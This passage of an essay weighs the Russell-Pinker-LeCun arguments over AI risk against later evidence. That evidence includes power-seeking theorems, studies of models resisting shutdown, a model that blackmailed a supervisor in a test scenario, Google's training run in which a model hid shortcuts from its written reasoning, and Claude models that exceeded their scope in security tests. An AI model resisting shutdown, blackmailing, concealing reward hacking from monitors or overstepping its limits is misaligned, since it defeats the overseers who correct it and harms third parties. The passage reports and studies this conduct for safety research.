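But Pinker also called fallacious an argument that Russell does make, that a machine has to survive to achieve its goal. He pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because it protects the colony and not itself. Russell did not answer these examples, though he could have. A phone makes no plans that being dropped could disrupt. A bee gives up its life when that serves its goal, and on Russell's account a machine would likewise protect itself only when that serves its goal. Pinker had refuted the claim that every intelligent system must put its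 own survival first, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on that claim.

In 2020, Pinker stated the argument for instrumental convergence quite fairly before rejecting it. Yet in 2022 a commenter on the Alignment Forum, responding to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, suggested that he hadn't read about it.

### One goal or many

Pinker considered a different scenario more common, in which a machine pursues a single goal and does terrible damage along the way, such as flooding a town because it was told to regulate the water behind a dam. He thought such scenarios were self-refuting. Engineers want a car to get from A to B as fast as possible, but they also install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. In his view, a machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be "self-evidently unintelligent".

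Pinker supported his argument by quoting Russell's remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because people "just call it building bridges". Pinker concluded that AI that avoids idiotic mistakes is simply AI, with no extra safeguards. But the remark supports Russell's case at least as well. Bridges stay up because engineers treat collapse as their own problem and study how it happens. Russell complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish. By that definition, the single-minded machine is not intelligent, but somebody could still build it, and it would be just as dangerous. Pinker granted that a "super-optimizer" with one goal would be a menace.

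Russell's main reply was that the number of goals makes no difference. To choose between plans, a machine with many goals has to weigh them against one another, which produces a single ranking of possible futures. Economists and engineers have studied this problem for more than fifty years as multi-attribute utility theory. The danger comes from whatever the ranking leaves out. Russell's example was the colour of the sky, which people leave off lists of human values because nobody is proposing to change it.

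Russell's 2014 argument about omitted variables also applies to a machine with many goals. Suppose a machine ranks energy plans by output, cost and safety. Two plans tie on output and safety, but one is slightly cheaper and turns the sky orange with pink stripes. The machine picks the cheaper plan. Giving it a thousand more goals doesn't change the choice if the plans also tie on those and none of them covers the color of the sky.

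Pinker objected that the scare stories all involve a single goal, and that no system can have zero risk. Russell invited him to write out the correct objective in his next paper, so that others could look for ways it fails. He compared this to moral philosophy, where nobody calls G. E. Moore naive for objecting to the idea that the good is simply pleasure.

Russell is clearly right about goals. A longer list of them makes a catastrophic omission less likely but can't rule one out. Pinker is right that paperclips and compulsory cancer experiments are a poor guide to what engineers will build. These thought experiments show that a kind of mistake is possible, but not how often anyone will make it. Russell did not claim to have a finished alternative. He said that a machine uncertain of its objective might still exploit the fact that human preferences change, by changing them, and that nobody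 yet knew which changes would be acceptable.

### Testing, and the limits of prediction

Pinker said that engineers should "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control over anything, which might catch mistakes its designers did not foresee. Russell answered that we cannot even test ordinary software properly. He cited Intel, which tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed an arithmetic fault. (He said the fault was in multiplication, but it was in division.) There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, so billions of tests leave almost all of them untried.

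Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, would have caught the Pentium fault. For a powerful AI, though, the proof would have to cover the machine's effects on the world as well as its internal workings, and somebody would first have to specify which effects people want. Russell said it would be extremely hard to get any real confidence from testing, though he did not call it useless.

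Pinker then argued that if the world is too complicated for engineers to predict how a machine will fail, it is also too complicated for the machine to outwit everybody. People react chaotically, he said, and nobody can learn about the physical world faster than experiments allow, yet in the frightening scenarios the machine's plans always work flawlessly. This was probably his best argument of the conversation. Russell agreed that some ideas in the existential-risk community are physically impossible, such as a machine that could predict a person's words a hundred years ahead.

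Still, guaranteeing safety is the harder task, because an engineer has to rule out every serious failure, while a machine needs only one plan that works and can try again when a plan goes wrong. A system can also do large-scale damage without being clever. Russell cited fossil-fuel companies and social media's click-maximising algorithms as examples, as he had in his debate with LeCun. Pinker's argument makes a flawless takeover less believable, but it is less reassuring about clumsy systems with a lot of power.

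### Killer gerbils and nuclear power

Pinker also attacked a way of reasoning about risk that he had heard from people worried about extinction. If a trillion people might live in the future, then even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means losing a thousand expected lives, and anyone who imagines a larger future population gets a larger number. By this logic, he said, we should also guard against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils that nibble everyone to death.

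Russell asked whether Pinker would be so dismissive if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding toxic killer gerbils. His reply refutes the comparison, because the investment gives us a reason to take AI seriously that we don't have for gerbils. It rightly doesn't challenge Pinker's general point that a formula justifying unlimited spending on any danger, however improbable, is a bad guide to policy. Russell's own case doesn't rely on that formula, but he didn't offer a probability in its place.

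Pinker also argued that worry does harm, and he gave nuclear power as his example. He said that Three Mile Island killed nobody and that the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation, yet fear of accidents stopped other countries from building reactors as France had, which would have helped with climate change. He thought that fear could hold back AI in the same way, and that clever people who worry about AI might otherwise be working on pandemics, nuclear war or Alzheimer's disease.

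Russell drew the opposite lesson from nuclear power. The industry's experts had insisted that nothing could go wrong, and voters turned against the technology after Chernobyl and Fukushima. He said that refusing to discuss how AI might fail was like the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl continuing to assert that nothing bad was happening.

The history fits both readings. Pinker may be right that the public overreacted, but the accidents set off the reaction, and better precautions might have prevented them. Neither man showed whether discussing the dangers of AI in advance makes a similar backlash more or less likely. The complaint about wasted talent is harder to assess without first deciding how large the risk is. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, had already made this objection to *Enlightenment Now*, granting that we should spend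 resources on AI only if the risk is serious but pointing out that this is the question in dispute.

### What they agreed on, and what they got wrong

Even so, Pinker said at the end that most of his assessment of AI agreed with Russell's, and both expected great benefits from it. Asked for a forecast, Russell said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He thought people would probably get early warnings and then either restrict further development or work out how to make it provably safe. He expected superintelligence by the end of the century, later than most experts did. He said that he and Pinker both thought the future would probably be good but disagreed about how to make sure of it.

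Russell and Pinker disagreed more sharply about autonomous weapons. Pinker thought people should compare these weapons with the bombs and artillery that have killed millions. Russell partly agreed, but was concerned about scale. He estimated that armies in the Second World War fired about 3,000 bullets for every person killed, which would cost about $1,000 today, and thought a small killer drone would be far cheaper. A few people could also launch millions of these drones, whereas each rifle needs a soldier to carry it.

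Russell and Pinker also agreed that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, would not be enough to produce general intelligence. Russell said that the field would stall unless it brought back older ideas such as explicit reasoning and knowledge. When people proposed surpassing human intelligence by making the networks a thousand times larger, he said, "I just smile." Pinker thought that in some ways the field had already stalled. He said that a digital assistant asked for fast-food restaurants other than McDonald's lists the nearest McDonald's. He also suggested that an AI would need to learn from something like 60 million other diseases and their cures before it could cure cancer.

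Russell and Pinker had both underestimated how far neural networks could go. Russell predicted that machines would come to understand language during the 2020s, at least in a simplified sense, but he expected this to take a combination of deep learning with symbolic and probabilistic methods. The systems that did it were mostly larger neural networks with much more training. Engineers also changed how they trained them, so this doesn't prove that size alone was enough.

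The mistake matters more to Pinker's case than to Russell's. Pinker had cited the limits of deep learning as a reason to doubt superintelligence, whereas Russell's argument is about what a capable machine would do with a bad objective, however engineers build the machine. If capable machines arrive sooner, there is less time to solve that problem.

Pinker kept his doubts for longer. In 2022 he joined an email debate about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker was among those more impressed by the model's blunders than by its abilities. In March 2023 Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quoted him as saying that discussions of the AI threat were "unmoored" from real AI, evolutionary biology and the history of technology. He complained that people reached their conclusions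 through long chains of dubious assumptions. A long chain loses probability at every step, but what remains can still be significant. For example, five steps with an 80 percent chance each leave about 33 percent.

### Pinker and Scott Alexander in 2026

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had taken part in the 2022 debate and thought that events had since proved Pinker wrong. On September 20, 2026, he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that formal debates reward zingers and do little to establish the truth. He apologised for any offence but stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip machine. He also repeated his objection to treating intelligence as a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to AI. He argued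 that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

On October 6, Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument needs no more philosophical claim than this. He listed occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker had doubted that AI would get much better. The question in 2022 was whether larger models would learn to add one trophy to two. Alexander wrote that GPT-4 could do this, and that an internal OpenAI model just beyond GPT-6 had recently solved Navier-Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker noted that a chatbot could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said he doubted the technology would improve exponentially.

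Alexander also cited evidence for a single scale of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as Pinker himself has written, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Similarly, the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts. This weakens Pinker's claim that comparisons of general intelligence are meaningless. His point that knowledge takes observation and experiment still counts against scenarios that need an all-knowing machine, but a machine could be dangerous long before it knew everything.

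Pinker (2026) replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* on November 23. He opened with "AI 2027", a forecast Alexander had co-written. In one of its endings, an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker noted that Alexander had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. The gerbil argument no longer applied to a number that size, and Pinker now disputed the number itself. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical summary of the exchange, called such estimates "moods with decimal points". Pinker is right that nobody can calculate the odds from past extinctions, but that uncertainty is not evidence that the risk is low.

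Robbins also reports that Pinker thought AI's reliance on chips and electricity that people produce was insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expected people to hand over that control. The reliance does protect people for now. In "AI 2027" the machines build their own factories before they kill anyone, so the scenario depends on how much of that work people let them take over. By then Pinker and Alexander were closer on policy than the tone of their letters suggests. Robbins reports that both considered AI dangerous and wanted governments to regulate it. Pinker had still not given up his oldest objection. He had asked on Edge in 2014 whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, and the same question appears in the notes to *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a podcast interview published on November 27.

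Russell had moved in the other direction. In February 2026 he warned that AI companies were playing Russian roulette, a metaphor that doesn't give an estimate of the risk but suggests he found the danger plausible. His argument about fixed objectives had not changed, but his optimism in 2020 had assumed that people would restrict AI if they got a warning and did not know how to make it safe. In 2023 he signed the letter asking for a six-month pause, but the companies did not pause.

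## Whether machines resist being switched off and designers get objectives wrong

Russell told LeCun and Pinker that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and that competent people will give powerful machines wrong objectives. There is now evidence on both claims. Researchers have studied shutdown with proofs and experiments, and AI companies have begun to publish accounts of their training mistakes.

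### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Russell's coffee robot had a single reward function, a rule that assigns a reward to each state the robot can be in. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Oregon State University, wanted to know what happens across all possible reward functions. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start with a Markov decision process without specifying the rewards, then ask how many reward functions would make a given action part of the best possible plan.

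Suppose a robot can end up permanently switched off, working in the kitchen or working in the garden, and it chooses whichever state has the highest long-run reward. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states, and being switched off gets the 3 in two of them. In the other four, the robot avoids shutdown. With 99 kinds of work instead of two, being off would be best in 1 percent of the assignments. The robot doesn't need a wish to survive to avoid shutdown, because it can do more things while it is running.

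Turner and colleagues extend this to more complicated environments by swapping rewards between states. If the futures open to an agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, every reward function that favours the narrower choice has a swapped version that favours the wider one. At least as many reward functions therefore favour the wider choice as the narrower one. They define power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. In Pac-Man, their example, a player caught by a ghost can do nothing more. Under most possible reward functions for the game, the best long-run policy avoids dying immediately, even though most of these functions look nothing like the real score.

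This undermines the argument that machines won't protect themselves because they did not evolve, since a preference for staying on can come from the structure of the environment. Turner also noticed a logical slip in the summary printed with LeCun and Zador's article. Even if evolution leads to a survival instinct, something else could too.

The theorem does not refute LeCun's main argument, however, because it counts reward functions without predicting which ones designers will choose. Most arrangements of letters are gibberish, but people still write sentences, and designers might likewise choose objectives from the minority that favour shutting down on request. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and reply only that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. Their proof also covers only optimal behaviour in finite models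 where the agent can observe the whole situation, and the shutdown result further assumes that the agent maximises its long-run average reward. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely but have not proved this.

Turner later reviewed the Facebook thread and found the debate badly confused, though he often agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. He thought they should have chosen one environment to represent the real world and said what objectives a machine might have. They could then have argued about how probable it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that a machine would learn to do it. The criticism is fair, since each debater had a different model in mind and nobody estimated how likely any of them was.

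Turner's theorem treats a reward function as specifying what an agent wants, which he has since called a misconception about how AI works. He argues that in many cases a reward acts more like a setting for how strongly each training example changes the network. Such training builds up ways of behaving, and the finished system need not pursue reward at all. We therefore can't use a theorem about what maximises reward to predict what a trained system will do.

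Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to narrow this gap in 2023. They assumed that a system is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, then placed it in a new situation. In the cases they constructed, most of those reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that training carries over to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. This is a good reason to reject the assumption of equal likelihood, but it does not settle how reliably respect for shutdown requests will carry over, and Thorstad grants that models do not always behave well in unfamiliar situations.

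### Shutdown tests on language models

Experiments can test whether trained systems resist being switched off. Thorstad reports a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

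That looks like the coffee robot, but the models may have misunderstood what the user wanted. They had instructions to finish the problems and none to accept shutdown, so a model trying to do what the user wanted could have treated the shutdown as an interruption to work around. Clearer instructions help to separate the two explanations, because a model that has merely misunderstood should then comply.

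Most of the models stopped resisting when the prompt told them to allow shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the prompt added that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had found in 2025 that they could eliminate resistance in three leading models by spelling out how to comply. Resistance also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model that cared about its own survival would have had more reason to resist after hearing that.

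Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for another result that Thorstad discusses. In a 2025 experiment with fictional emails, Anthropic's Claude 4 blackmailed a supervisor who was planning to shut it down. Few people would need to be told that blackmail was unwelcome. But the researchers had built the scenario to include both a threat to the model and a means of blackmail, so the result shows that such behaviour can occur, but not how often it would.

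Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer a risk of catastrophe from the maths test. The task was harmless, it was a single study, and most of the resistance came from one model. The last reason is only partly fair, because all three of the most capable models resisted until someone clarified the instructions. The results support both LeCun's view that a simple safeguard can change a machine's behaviour and Russell's view that a machine may treat shutdown as an obstacle when its instructions don't mention it. But shutdown would have interrupted only a few maths problems. In the coffee example, the penalty needed to protect the human grew with the value of the task. Nobody knows whether a sentence in a prompt would work as well when shutdown would interrupt a much more valuable task.

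### The off-switch game

Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to prevent anyone from pressing its off button. Thorstad replies that the proof does not account for the effect of being asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. He argues that a machine that cared about human preferences would likewise take a shutdown request as a sign that carrying on might be harmful. Thorstad uses this point against arguments for existential risk, but Russell's remedy is based on the same idea.

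*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models the remedy as a game between a human and a robot that is unsure what would be best for her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The payoff is zero if the robot is off.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.8 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.2 to its being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits and the human knows which case it is, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because the human's decision depends on whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always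 judges correctly, a robot never loses by waiting, and strictly gains whenever it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

If the human judges wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*, or 8 − 12*e*. At *e* = 0.1 this is 6.8, still better than acting at once. At *e* = 1/3 it is 4, the same as acting at once, and above that the robot does better to ignore her. People would sometimes want this. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the child switch it off.

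The robot's incentive to wait also shrinks as it learns. Once it is certain that the action is worth +10, waiting is worth only 10 × (1 − *e*), so acting is better if there is any chance of error. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. It is harmless if the robot is right, but if the robot has become certain of something false, the human can no longer correct it when she most needs to.

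Making the robot permanently unsure is not a good solution either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. Their model also treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information. They note that if the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it could from them and then decide for itself.

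*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by other researchers, called two of the game's assumptions typically unrealistic: that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve, and that human errors follow a particular formula under which serious mistakes are rarer than trivial ones. It shows that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. This more general analysis still contains the conflict between the robot's doubt and the human's mistakes.

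*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that what each player can see also matters. Suppose the robot has good evidence that the action is worth +10, but the human cannot see this evidence and would sensibly veto the action. The robot then does better for her by going ahead. A very capable machine would often know things that its supervisors do not, so this problem may be most serious in the cases that worry Russell most.

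The game also starts with a robot that already wants what is best for the human, so it shows that such a robot would often accept correction, but not how to build one. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried a different approach, training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad objects to the loss of performance. In one small game, an agent can press a button to get more time and collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses it, but Cullen's agents choose at random, no matter how many extra coins are available. People would have to decide whether the added safety was worth the lost performance.

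### Google's training error

One of Russell's collaborators has described a case that bears on whether designers make the mistakes he expects. Anca Dragan co-wrote the off-switch paper and later worked on AI safety at Google. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Google had accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working towards an answer.

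The model learned to mention shortcuts less often. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

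Russell could fairly cite this as a case of competent designers getting an objective wrong. Google wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the objective it set also rewarded the model for not mentioning them. LeCun could reply that this was a small run, not part of any production model, and that Google found the error, published it and uses it to explain why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning. Facebook had likewise replaced click-through as an objective.

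The two cases differ in an important way, though, because Google's mistake hid some of the evidence that engineers would use to find it. Anyone who looked only at the written reasoning would have seen a 61 percent fall and might have thought the penalty was working. Google also examined the solutions, so it could tell that the penalty was not working. Pinker's advice to test thoroughly is sound here, as long as the test measures something the training has not distorted.

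Anthropic made the same kind of mistake as Google. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog commentary on a report that Anthropic published in August 2026, lists several of the company's disclosures, including that it had exposed models' reasoning to pressure from grading and had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Such errors can therefore occur when companies train models they intend to use.

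### Whether better containment would be enough

LeCun explained a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents differently. In Fortune on October 1, he said that the agents had done what people asked and that the people had contained them badly. His view counts against stories of machines rebelling but not against Russell's argument, because a request that leads obedient agents to an unacceptable result has left something out. People would then have made two errors, giving an incomplete request and containing the agents badly.

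Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. LeCun's diagnosis fits these cases well because the model had false information about where it was.

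The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the rate is a poor guide to how its public models behave. Stronger containment would have prevented the harm but would not have changed the model's willingness to exceed its task.

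The four earlier incidents also show how long it can take to find a problem. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth in August, seven months after it happened, in transcripts that the scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. LeCun was right that engineers would look for such failures and find them, but in this case they found the failure months after the harm had occurred.

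METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

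This judgement supports LeCun's view that existing systems are not an existential threat. It offers less support for his confidence in safeguards, because limited capability protects people only until systems become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger of AI speeding up AI research, this time with much greater access to Anthropic's private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
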